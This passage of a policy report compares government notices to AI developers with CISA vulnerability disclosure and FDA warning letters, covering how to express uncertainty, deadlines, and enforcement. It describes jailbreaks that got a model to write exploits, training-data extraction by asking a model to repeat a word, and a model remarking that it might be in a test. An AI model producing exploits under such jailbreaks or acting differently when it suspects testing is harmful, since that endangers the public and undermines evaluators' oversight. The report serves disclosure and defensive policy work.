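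*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries, though the differences were smaller. But in older research reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 8% and 20% of participants thought a range made the source look dishonest or incompetent.

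These experiments measured what members of the public said about statistics that didn't threaten their income. A developer's lawyers are better at reading numbers than the public and have a motive to quote the low end of the range. But an admission of "some uncertainty" could help them much more, because it sets no limit on how wrong the government might be.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

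American intelligence agencies have a written standard for this, a directive known as ICD 203. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It sets out seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Several of its phrases have different meanings in climate reports:

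| Phrase | ODNI | IPCC | Median reader of IPCC sentences with no numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | over 90% | 86% |
| Likely | 55–80% | over 66% | 67% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | under 33% | 33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% | 33% |

The directive separates *likelihood*, the chance that something will happen, from *confidence*, how good the basis for that estimate is. A coin shows the difference. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who has been told that the coin is bent, but not which way, might also say 50%, with low confidence. New evidence could quickly change only the second estimate. (This kind of confidence is a judgment, unlike the 95% in a statistical interval.)

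Under the directive, analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They must also explain why they are uncertain, state the assumptions their argument depends on, and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their minds. These rules would suit a notice to an AI developer. The NSA is already subject to the directive, though the agency's benchmark results may not count as intelligence analysis. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so the directive does not apply to it.

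The agencies have struggled to apply their own rule. A paper from the government's National Intelligence University (2024), written around 2019, says that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It adds that the two scales aren't fully separate. An analyst can't sensibly call an invasion almost certain and express low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the directive's framework.

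A notice can give test results as counts, because "6 of 40" is shorter and clearer than a word like "likely". For judgments about attackers, where nobody has a count, a word like "likely" with a range in brackets is useful. "Low confidence" is useful only if the notice gives the reason, such as that the testers tried the jailbreak on only one kind of program.

### "We cannot rule out"

Testers often write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. The phrase is almost always true, since no number of failures proves that a model can't do something. It can also describe very different situations:

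- nobody tested for the capability;
- the model failed, but the testers made few attempts or had weak tools;
- the model passed every task, so the test was too easy to find its limit;
- the testers have some evidence of the capability, but not enough to be sure.

A government has reason to worry if a model passes every task, but not merely because nobody ran a test. If the government writes only "we cannot rule out", the developer can't tell which of these happened.

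The phrase "cannot rule out" also rewards poor work, because the less a team tests, the more it can truthfully say it cannot rule out. If every attempt fails, a team that made 10 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 25%, while a team that made 300 can rule out anything much above 1%. Testers should say what they *can* rule out, for example "a success rate above 5%, with these tools and this budget", and what further test would settle the rest.

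"Cannot rule out" is a proper reason to keep testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which preliminary tests that "cannot rule out" hazardous skills lead to in-depth tests with more elicitation. If the possible harm is grave enough, a government might also act before the deeper tests are finished, and it should then say that it is acting as a precaution. How sure it must be before giving an order depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the evidence. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, and writing "cannot rule out" makes it easy to avoid them.

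### A vague sentence rewritten

Consider this invented but typical warning: "We cannot rule out that malicious actors may be able to use the model to carry out serious cyberattacks." If the testers had the results from the start of this section, they could write this instead:

> Our testers used one jailbreak to try to get the public version of the model to write a working exploit for a known flaw. They succeeded in 6 of 40 separate conversations (15%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 30%). We limited each conversation to 10 million tokens and did not test whether a higher limit raises the rate. In 4 of the 34 failures the model wrote that it might be in a test, so the rate for real users could be higher. We think it likely (55–80%) that a novice programmer who had the jailbreak could get the same result within a week. We have low confidence in that estimate because only professionals have tried.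 We would withdraw it if five novices tried and all failed.

The opening sentence alone would be a large improvement, because the developer can check it by running the same jailbreak 40 times. In the last sentence, the government commits to a fair test of its guess. If novices succeeded 55% of the time, the chance that all five would fail is less than 2%.

The passage includes details that weaken the government's case, such as the 34 failures and the fact that the flaw was already known. The developer would find both within a day of starting its own tests, and would trust the next notice less if the government had left them out.

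## How CISA tells vendors about software vulnerabilities

Software companies have received notices about dangerous flaws for decades, and several proposals for AI copy the system for sending them. In the United States, much of that system runs through CISA, the cybersecurity agency that also helped set up the government's tests of frontier models. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, and the *vendor* is the company that makes the software. In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately, the vendor gets time to write a fix (a *patch*), and the public hears about it afterward.

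### One flaw, from report to deadline

Lantronix sells small devices that connect old equipment, such as factory controllers, to modern networks. When someone fails to log in to one of these devices, the EDS5000, it runs a command to record the username without checking what the username contains. An attacker without a password can therefore enter a command as the username, and the device will run it with full privileges. Francesco La Spina and Stanislav Dashevskyi of the security company Forescout reported this flaw and seven others to CISA.

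*Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes what normally happens next. Bean leads the team at Idaho National Laboratory that handles such reports for CISA. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, opens a case and puts the researcher in touch with the vendor, usually through an online platform. The analyst asks the vendor to confirm the researcher's claim. If necessary, a government laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do. The vendor writes a patch, and the researcher tests it where possible. If the vendor can't produce a patch, the team works out other ways to reduce the danger. Both the vendor and the researcher review the public advisory before CISA publishes it.

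The vendor sees the evidence and can correct mistakes before outsiders read about the flaw. Anthropic did not have that chance with the June letter, although it already had Amazon's report.

How long the private stage lasts depends on who runs it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that also coordinates disclosures, normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, so a shorter limit wouldn't help. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing something basic, such as an operating system's core. CISA's policy is looser, and says the agency may publish after 45 days if the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule.

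Lantronix probably had longer than 45 days. The flaw's public identification number, CVE-2025-67038, suggests that someone reserved the number by the end of 2025, at least 69 days before the advisory. TechInformed's *CISA adds Lantronix flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* and the advisory itself supply the later dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 20 | Lantronix releases the patch |
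| March 10 | CISA publishes its advisory |
| April 5 | Forescout sees attackers exploit the flaw on a decoy device |
| June 23 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| June 26 | Deadline for federal civilian agencies to deal with it |

Forescout thinks the attackers may have discovered the flaw by studying the patch. This is a common problem with patches, because anyone can compare the new version of the software with the old one to see what changed. Customers who are slow to install a patch may be in more danger after its release than before. CISA listed the flaw 79 days after the first recorded attack, but it may not have known about that attack, because Forescout reported it only later.

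Some vendors do not cooperate, and others fix only part of the problem. Adversary Wire reports that in May 2026 CISA published an advisory on four critical flaws in ScadaBR, a program for controlling industrial equipment, whose vendor had stayed silent. Kovacs reports that a researcher disclosed flaws in products from Gardyn, which makes indoor gardens, in the summer of 2025, and later said the company had taken some steps but left critical issues unpatched. Another researcher sent the company expanded findings that October. Gardyn says it has since worked with CISA and fixed the flaws before they became public. A coordinator can catch a partial fix early by asking the original researcher to test the patch.

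### What the advisory contains

The vendor learns about the flaw from the private report. The public advisory is mainly for the vendor's customers, who have to install the patch. Most of the fields in CISA's *Lantronix EDS3000PS and EDS5000* (2026) would have a rough equivalent in a notice about an AI model:

| Field | Entry for Lantronix | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | One version of each of two products | The model version and its safeguards |
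| Risk evaluation | An attacker could bypass the login and run code with full privileges | What a user could get the model to do |
| Severity | 9.8 out of 10 for the worst flaw | A grade on a jailbreak scale |
| Description | The device puts the username into a command unchecked | The kind of request that gets past the safeguards |
| Remedy | Install a newer version (with a link) | The developer's repair |
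| Known exploitation | None reported to CISA "at this time" | Evidence of real misuse |
| Where customers use it | Worldwide, in communications, IT and critical manufacturing | The number and kind of users |
| Acknowledgments | Two researchers at Forescout | Who ran the test |
| Revision history | First published March 10 | The date and any corrections |

The entry on exploitation is a good model for admitting ignorance because it covers only what people had reported to CISA by the date of the advisory. Attackers were exploiting one of the flaws 26 days later, but that doesn't make the original statement wrong.

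The advisory has no field for a success rate, because an attack like this usually either works on a given version or doesn't. A notice about a jailbreak that works only some of the time would need that field.

CERT/CC also invites vendors to send a statement, and publishes it with its own notice even when the vendor disputes the center's assessment. If Commerce had done this in June, Congress could have read the government's finding and Anthropic's baseline argument side by side.

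### Severity, exploitation and priority

Security teams get far more warnings than they can act on at once, so they have several ways to rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage that could do. One of the other Lantronix flaws, which scores 7.2, lets an attacker run commands while deleting security credentials, but only after logging in to an account with high privileges. The username flaw, which scores 9.8, gives the same control to someone with no account.

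A CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, so CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. The catalog records past attacks and doesn't predict future ones. When CISA added the Lantronix flaw, NHS England warned British hospitals about it but judged further exploitation "unlikely". Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-67038* lists a score of 0.47% for the flaw from EPSS, a statistical system that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days. A flaw can be extremely severe and already have been exploited, yet be unlikely to be attacked in the next month.

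Each organization still has to decide what to do about a flaw. A hospital whose patient monitors depend on an exposed EDS5000 has more reason to hurry than a shop that uses one for a barcode scanner behind a firewall. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for making this choice. The user answers questions such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the organization and the public depend on the system. The tree ends in one of four decisions, which CISA calls Track, Track*, Attend and Act. "Track" means fixing the flaw during regular updates, and "Act" means bringing in the organization's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

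Only part of this system exists for AI. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 serves roughly the same purpose as CVSS, though it includes some of SSVC's criteria. Governments don't appear to publish a list of jailbreaks that criminals have used. In June the two sides argued mostly about severity, and neither seems to have published evidence that anyone had used the Fable jailbreak in an attack. Such evidence would have greatly strengthened the case for a sudden shutdown, and a search that found none would have weakened it.

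### Who has to obey

CISA can give orders, called *binding operational directives*, to civilian agencies in the federal executive branch. These directives don't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and the intelligence agencies, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains.

That directive, issued on June 10, 2026, sets the current rules. It bases the deadline for each repair on four yes-or-no or two-way questions:

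- Can the public reach the affected system over the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers can combine in 16 ways, and the directive sets deadlines based on the combination. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered vulnerability, and each agency answers the first itself. A similar division of labor seems sensible for AI. The government could supply its test results and any intelligence about misuse, and the developer could supply the number of users and the evidence in its logs.

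The four questions do not include the flaw's CVSS severity score. A 2019 directive had given agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones on internet-facing systems. The change makes sense because attackers never use most of the severe flaws. CISA (2026) describes the aim as fixing high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while putting off lower-risk ones.

Agencies have 180 days from June 10 to start meeting the new timetable, according to Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck. That period ends on December 7, 2026. But CISA was already setting deadlines of a few days for individual flaws. It gave agencies three days for the Lantronix flaw. In late October it gave them until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*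 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The directive binds the agencies as users of software, but it doesn't require Lantronix or any other vendor to write a patch. Vendors can be slow to do so. Zimbra's developer, for example, took almost a month to patch a flaw in its email and collaboration program after disclosing it (Geller, 2026, *CISA orders agencies to fix exploited Zimbra vulnerability*). CISA only advises private companies that use the software. Its acting director said that it "strongly encourages" them to adopt similar measures (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

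But some private companies have little practical choice, because the government is their customer. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making updated vulnerability rules mandatory by December 7 to match the directive. The directive doesn't apply directly to federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those who run agency systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Similarly, if an AI developer sells to the government, one office's advice to it could become another office's condition for buying from it.

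Agencies seem to repair flaws faster than companies that receive only advice. Bitsight, which rates organizations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organizations to repair a KEV flaw by its deadline. The deadlines were usually a few weeks, but across the organizations Bitsight studied, critical KEV flaws took an average of 137 days to repair and high-severity ones took 238, according to The Register.

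The legal duty may not explain the whole difference, since agencies also get help from CISA and must report their progress to it. Fear of punishment probably explains little, because the directive in force during Bitsight's study did not penalize agencies for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

More recent figures suggest that organizations are falling further behind on repairs. Tenable, a security company, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organizations fully repaired a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they repaired 38%.

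### Experiments on warning messages

Comparisons like Bitsight's can't separate the effect of a message from the effects of other differences between recipients. Researchers have isolated the message's effect better by warning some operators and not others.

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. Three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, looked for servers that were still vulnerable and found contacts for more than 150,000 of them. They emailed one group of contacts immediately and left the other as a control group for about a week. In that time, the emailed operators patched 39.5% of their servers and the control group patched 26.8%. The emails raised patching by almost half, even though Heartbleed had already been in the news for weeks.

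Later studies found smaller effects. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) warned thousands of operators about several problems, including industrial controllers exposed to the internet. They varied the message's recipient, level of detail, and language, and whether it linked to a website with more information. Detailed emails sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, and sending the information through national cybersecurity teams worked less well. But even the best messages led only about 11% more of the contacts to act, and reminders didn't help.

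Most vulnerability reports never reach anyone who can fix the problem. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock and colleagues (2016) sent 35,832 reports about a set of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, but recipients received only 2,064 of them, or 5.8%. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), a follow-up with more than 24,000 domains, Stock and colleagues studied why notifications were failing. Spam filters stopped some emails, and some recipients distrusted the ones that arrived. Others knew about the flaw but hesitated to fix it. The researchers also tried social media and the telephone, but neither looked more promising than email.

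An AI developer has a security team that expects such reports, and it already knows the government's testers, so almost all of the difficulty that Stock and colleagues measured in reaching people disappears. Their finding that many people read a warning and still do nothing is more relevant, though a website owner who ignores an email from strangers may have reasons that wouldn't apply to OpenAI. Li and colleagues found that detailed notices worked slightly better, which is some support for putting the evidence in the notice, but nobody has tested this on large companies.

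Maass and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, ran the experiment most relevant to the wording of an official letter. They found German websites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without a setting that hides part of each visitor's internet address, which exposed the owners to legal liability. They assigned 4,754 sites at random to different warnings or to a control group that got none. The warnings varied in three ways:

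- the sender was a private individual, a computer science research group or a legal research group;
- the medium was email or a paper letter;
- the message described the problem as one of privacy or of legal compliance, with some versions also mentioning fines.

Overall, 56.6% of the owners who got a warning fixed the problem, against 9.2% of the control group. The rate was 76.3% for letters from the legal group that framed the problem as one of compliance, and 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that framed it as one of privacy. Because these warnings differed in medium, sender and framing, the gap of 42 percentage points can't be credited to the legal language alone.

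The experiment suggests that a recipient takes a problem more seriously when the consequences of ignoring it are clear. Paper notices that cite the law are reasonable for a small business, which may never have heard from a lawyer about its website. The repair in the experiment was also simple, and the researchers offered a tool that checked whether it had worked. A large AI developer has its own lawyers, who will ask whether the cited law applies, as lawyers did with the June letter. Legal language might then draw attention away from the engineering.

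CISA has run its own warning program, the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, since 2023. It looks for internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use, and warns their owners. In the program's first year, CISA sent 1,754 warnings. In 852 of those cases, or 49%, the owner then patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline. The program had no control group, so it is unclear how many of these owners acted because of the warning. In the Heartbleed experiment, owners patched more than a quarter of the servers in about a week without a warning.

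There are too few frontier developers to run an experiment like these on them. But one developer can receive many reports, as OpenAI did in 2025. Government testers could randomly choose whether to send each minor finding with full transcripts or a short summary, then compare how long the repairs took and how many lasted. Dozens of reports would still give only a rough answer, but the evidence would come from a frontier developer.

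### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Two proposals adapt coordinated disclosure to different problems in AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses flaws that outsiders find in AI systems. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programs in which developers promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

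CERT/CC may tell several vendors about a software flaw at once. This practice matters for AI because a jailbreak written for one model often works on others. After the warning about Fable, a similar body could have sent the jailbreak to every major developer and asked each to test it. That would have stopped more misuse if the technique worked widely, and it would have tested Anthropic's claim that other models gave the same results.

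AI researchers have used coordinated disclosure successfully. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later. They warned that blocking this request would stop one exploit without fixing the underlying fault, the model's memorization of the data. A patch for a jailbreak often has the same limitation, so the close-out should specify which variants the testers tried.

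A repair for a jailbreak is easier to distribute than an ordinary software patch if the model runs on the developer's servers, because it reaches all users at once. The developer doesn't have to persuade thousands of customers to install it, and attackers can't exploit an old version while customers delay. Most of CISA's public advisory would therefore be unnecessary for such a jailbreak. The developer should still search its records for earlier uses of the jailbreak, much as CISA requires agencies to check for intruders after a flaw enters the KEV catalog. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for only 30 days, so some of the evidence could be gone before a slow notice arrives.

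### When there is nothing to patch

The process for reporting software flaws suits dangerous AI capabilities less well. A software flaw is a mistake that the vendor and its customers want fixed, whereas a dangerous capability usually stays in the model behind safeguards, and other developers will probably build models with the same capability.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes that anyone who finds a dangerous capability, including the developer, should report it to a central coordinator, preferably in the government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to *defenders*, who can do something about the danger. Defenders include the developer, government agencies, companies that run data centers and, for biological risks, companies that make DNA to order.

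Suppose a developer finds that a model partway through training can attack the computers that run power grids. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, and CISA checks the result. The developer can then protect the model's weights from theft and delay its release while grid operators use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. A government could also test whether other models have the same capability. Anthropic's Glasswing program put part of this idea into practice, although Anthropic ran it rather than a government.

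*The Patch Factory*, CISA's diagram of the whole process, notes that not everything "can or will be patched" and that other countermeasures are sometimes necessary. For a software flaw, the product's customers usually take a temporary measure, such as disconnecting a device. Countering an AI capability may instead take years of work by people who have never used the model.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders can act in time only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get access to a model that has it. The scheme is therefore most useful before release. Once an open-weight model is public, attackers can get it and will soon learn about the capability. The scheme also needs a clear definition of what to report, and many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague. If companies report everything to avoid liability, they could overwhelm the coordinator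 with minor findings. The proposal also built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The 45-day limit is the part of the software system that would work least well for AI models. It works for software because the threat of publication pushes the vendor to finish a patch, which customers can then install to protect themselves. Publishing a model's dangerous capability after 45 days would pressure a developer that may be unable to remove it, and would tell attackers which model to try. But if the capability were kept secret forever, people who could prepare for it would never learn that they need to. A better publication date would depend on how far defenders have got with their preparations and how soon attackers are likely to have a model with the same capability.

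## How FDA warning letters work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates food, medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco in the United States. When it concludes that a company has broken the law, it often sends a *warning letter*. FDA sends thousands of these a year, according to *Can a Citizen Petition Denial Turn a Warning Letter Into Final Agency Action?* (Dickos, 2026). Unlike a vendor with a software flaw to patch, a company that gets one may believe that its product is fine and that FDA has misread the law. The letter is officially only advice, but companies take it seriously because of what may follow.

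### From inspection to close-out

For a drug factory, the process usually starts with an inspection. The inspectors give the managers a list of the problems they saw, known as Form 483. The company can start fixing the problems at once and write to FDA about the fixes. Under its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), FDA usually doesn't need to send a warning letter if the company has already fixed the problems, but a promise to fix them generally isn't enough.

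The office that inspected the factory has 15 working days to recommend a letter. The FDA center for that kind of product then has another 15 to approve or reject it. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Inside Warning Letters* (2025) concludes that a company should expect any letter within 30 working days of the inspection.

Legal review can add to the delay. From 2001, FDA's chief counsel had to review every letter, but in 2009 the agency limited the requirement to letters with significant legal issues so that it could send the rest faster, according to *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration*. The 2024 manual again includes procedures for the lawyers to review every letter. FDA Law Blog reports that the agency's new internal operating model for drug factories, in effect since October 21, 2026, covers who evaluates a facility and who makes the final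 decision on how to classify the inspection.

Thirty working days is six weeks, whereas Commerce wrote to Anthropic about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the Fable jailbreak with the White House. But FDA doesn't rely on warning letters in emergencies. Under its manual, the agency may act without one in some cases, including flagrant violations and those with "a reasonable possibility of injury or death".

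FDA addresses a warning letter to the most senior person it can identify at the company. The letter should cite the law, describe the violation in enough detail for the company to correct it, and assess any corrections the company has already reported. The company usually has 15 working days to reply. FDA may ask the company to list each step it has taken or will take, give a completion date and attach proof. In most letters, FDA also invites a company that disagrees to send its reasoning and evidence.

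If the reply looks adequate, FDA checks that the company kept its promises, usually by inspecting again. It can send a close-out letter only after this check, and only if it has found no other significant violations. It should send the letter within 65 working days of having the information it needs. If the problems return after a close-out letter, FDA can take enforcement action without another warning.

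FDA never closes out a violation that by its nature can't be corrected. It may also refuse to close a case if the company has only removed claims from a website, because the company could easily put them back. Both rules would make sense for AI, because a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights but can easily loosen a filter on its own servers. A government that closes a case because of a new filter should therefore plan to test later versions too.

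### The ear candle letters

An ear candle is a hollow tube of waxed fabric. The user puts one end in an ear and lights the other. In February 2010 the FDA sent warning letters to 15 companies that made or distributed ear candles, and some of the companies sued. *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (Garland, 2012), the appeals court's opinion in that case, quotes the letters at length.

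A typical FDA letter, sent to a company selling ear candles, began with the violation. Citing the labeling, FDA wrote, "it appears your ear candles are intended to mitigate or treat" allergies, headaches, colds and other disorders. A product sold for such purposes is legally a medical device, and the company had no approval or clearance to sell one. The company could check both points against its own records and see how to answer, for example by showing that it made no medical claims.

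FDA then mentioned reports of injuries, including burns and ruptured eardrums. The passages in the opinion don't include the number of injuries or the number of candles sold, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous ear candles are. FDA didn't need strong evidence of danger, because selling an unapproved device is illegal even if nobody gets hurt. A government that calls an AI model dangerous without alleging that the developer broke a rule has no other basis for its warning if its evidence of danger is weak.

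FDA then cited the sections of the law under which it considered the candles "adulterated" and "misbranded". These are legal terms, and a device can count as adulterated merely because it lacks approval. FDA asked the company to correct the problem promptly and to stop marketing and distributing the candles. It told the company where to find the requirements for an approval application, and said it would evaluate whatever the company submitted. Finally, it warned that failure to correct the violations "may result in regulatory action", such as seizure of the goods, a court injunction or fines.

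The quoted passages don't discuss any earlier reply from the company. After an inspection, FDA would normally add a passage on whether the repairs reported so far were adequate. A notice to an AI developer often needs one too, because the developer may have already patched something. Anthropic, for example, had already made a first set of changes to Fable, which CAISI and the NSA judged inadequate.

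### Why courts rarely review the letters

The ear candle companies sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally allows challenges only to final agency action. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The D.C. Circuit held that the letters met neither condition. FDA had offered to consider more information, had written only that it "may" act, and had not ordered anyone to do anything.

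According to the companies, an FDA official said at a meeting in March 2010 that the agency did not intend to approve ear candles at all. But under FDA's rules, an employee's oral statements don't bind the agency, and officials at the same meeting said they would wait for the company's response before deciding what to do.

The court contrasted the FDA's letters with letters the Environmental Protection Agency had sent to pesticide makers. An earlier court had allowed a challenge to the EPA letters because they stated the agency's "unequivocal position" on its legal powers. Tentative wording therefore helps protect a letter from legal challenge, and "it appears" may reflect legal caution more than doubt about the facts. An AI developer would have trouble telling which it reflects. A government could avoid the confusion by stating separately that it has not made a final decision.

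The Supreme Court declined to hear the ear candle case, and courts around the country have reached similar conclusions about warning letters, according to the law firm Covington (2021). Some lawyers have looked for a way around these rulings. Yeary (2019) describes a D.C. Circuit decision that a letter from the federal Medicare agency was final because it applied the law to one company's facts and told the company to change its rebate calculations. Yeary thought this sounded uncomfortably like a warning letter. But the Medicare agency had finished deciding, whereas FDA takes care to write that it has not.

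In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed a different approach in *Hybrid Pharma LLC v. Food and Drug Administration*. Hybrid Pharma, which prepares drugs for hospitals and clinical trials, had received warning letters in 2018 and 2022. In August 2023 it filed a *citizen petition*, a formal request for FDA to take or reverse an action, asking the agency to rescind both letters. FDA refused in September 2024. FDA accepts that its answer to a citizen petition is final. It argued that this did not open the letters themselves to challenge, but the judge disagreed.

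Dickos calls the decision the first of its kind. It is only a trial court's ruling that the lawsuit can continue, and the judge did not consider whether the letters were justified. The ruling came 29 months after the petition, and Hybrid Pharma had to sue once before to get FDA to answer, so few companies would find this a practical way to correct a mistake.

### Pressure without review

*The Whole Ball of Wax* (FDA Law Blog, 2012) reports that the ear candle companies told the Supreme Court their case would clarify "how far an agency can pressure citizens" before its position becomes final. Hybrid Pharma's allegations illustrate that pressure. It says that because of the letters, which FDA posts online, a clinical trial at Yale University stopped and Yale canceled all its orders. It also says Washington State refused it a license and it lost another customer as a result. If this is true,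 the letters did a lot of damage before FDA had proved anything in court.

FDA itself can add to the pressure. After a warning letter about manufacturing, it rates the factory unacceptable for the affected types of product until the agency closes the case. It may also withhold approval of new drugs to be made there, and other federal agencies may consider the company's record when they award contracts. The D.C. Circuit's view that a warning letter has no legal consequences may have been right for the ear candle companies, but it is harder to accept for a drug maker awaiting approval of a new product.

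FDA reasonably defends its letters as a chance for companies to correct problems voluntarily before the agency pursues enforcement, as it told the Supreme Court in a brief quoted by Bexis (2012). The law usually doesn't require FDA to warn anyone, so if every letter could lead to a lawsuit, FDA might send fewer and go straight to seizures and injunctions, which most companies would dislike more. A letter also gets the attention of senior managers, who control the money for repairs, and documents that the company knew about the problem.

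A company that disagrees can also ignore the letter and defend itself if FDA takes it to court. That is reasonable for a company that can wait, but it does little for one that is losing customers in the meantime, since FDA may never bring a case that would let the company clear its name. A quick internal appeal, decided by someone who had not worked on the letter, would address much of this problem with little added burden. Officials who informally press an AI developer to change a model could offer the same kind of appeal.

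### Whether the letters change what companies do

*An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing* (Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tobacco retailers obeyed FDA warning letters. The researchers randomly selected 100 of the 428 letters that FDA's tobacco center issued in 2020 and 2021. After exclusions, such as repeat letters to the same retailer, 89 retailers remained, most of which sold e-cigarettes. FDA had told each retailer to stop selling particular products within 15 days. The researchers checked the retailers' websites 3 to 18 months later.

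FDA had listed websites for 57 of the retailers. Here is what had happened to them:

| Result | Retailers | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Still listed a product FDA had named | 20 | 35% |
| No longer showed the named products | 13 | 23% |
| Site active, but the researchers couldn't tell | 14 | 25% |
| Site closed or locked behind a password | 10 | 18% |

So at least a third had not complied, and perhaps 40% had, if every closed or locked site had stopped selling the products. FDA would have posted any formal objection on its website, but it had posted no replies from any of the 89 retailers.

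An earlier study of letters from 2018 found that only 16.8% of online retailers had failed to correct their violations. Apollonio and colleagues conclude that retailers became less likely to comply after the COVID-19 pandemic began. They may be right, but the demands had also changed. Nearly all the 2018 violations involved selling or marketing e-cigarettes to minors, which a retailer can sometimes fix with a new label or an age check. Most of the later letters concerned products that the retailer couldn't legally sell, so complying meant giving up the income from them. Neither figure shows how many retailers changed because of the letter, since the 2024 study had no comparison group that got no letter.

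Some of the retailers may have doubted that FDA would act against them. FDA sent a company called Vapor Lab a warning letter in October 2021 but did not file a complaint seeking a fine until September 2024, after a new inspection, according to FDLI's *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA*. The maximum penalty was $21,903 for a single violation and about $1.46 million for all the violations in one proceeding, with higher limits in some cases. Fines of that size are a serious threat to a small shop, but less of one when FDA takes three years to seek them.

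A drug manufacturer has much more to lose, because it repeatedly needs FDA's approval. Frontier AI developers are probably somewhere in between. They deal with the government constantly and want its contracts, but in the United States they don't need a license to release a model. The tobacco results are therefore a poor guide to how a developer would respond to an advisory notice. They do suggest that a formal letter with a deadline isn't enough when compliance is expensive and enforcement is slow.

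### Complete response letters

FDA also writes to companies about products that are not yet on sale. If it reviews an application for a new drug and can't approve it as it stands, it sends a *complete response letter*. The letter lists the deficiencies, such as weak evidence that the drug works or problems at the factory, and may recommend how to fix them. The company can then address these and resubmit the application. Because the application is still pending, courts generally can't review these letters either. The D.C. Circuit (2022) dismissed a challenge by the drug company Nostrum for this reason.

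A complete response letter is the closest FDA equivalent to a notice about an unreleased AI model, since the company can respond without taking anything away from customers. But FDA doesn't have to include a threat, because the company can't sell the drug until FDA approves it.

For years FDA published these letters only after it had approved the drug. Until then, the company decided what patients and investors heard. FDA researchers, who could read the private letters, compared them with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015). They covered all 61 applications for which FDA's drug center first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters and press releases into separate statements and looked for matches.

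Companies' press releases matched only 93 of the 687 statements (14%) in the FDA's complete response letters, according to *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency* by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. They covered 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked and 22 of 150 about safety. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

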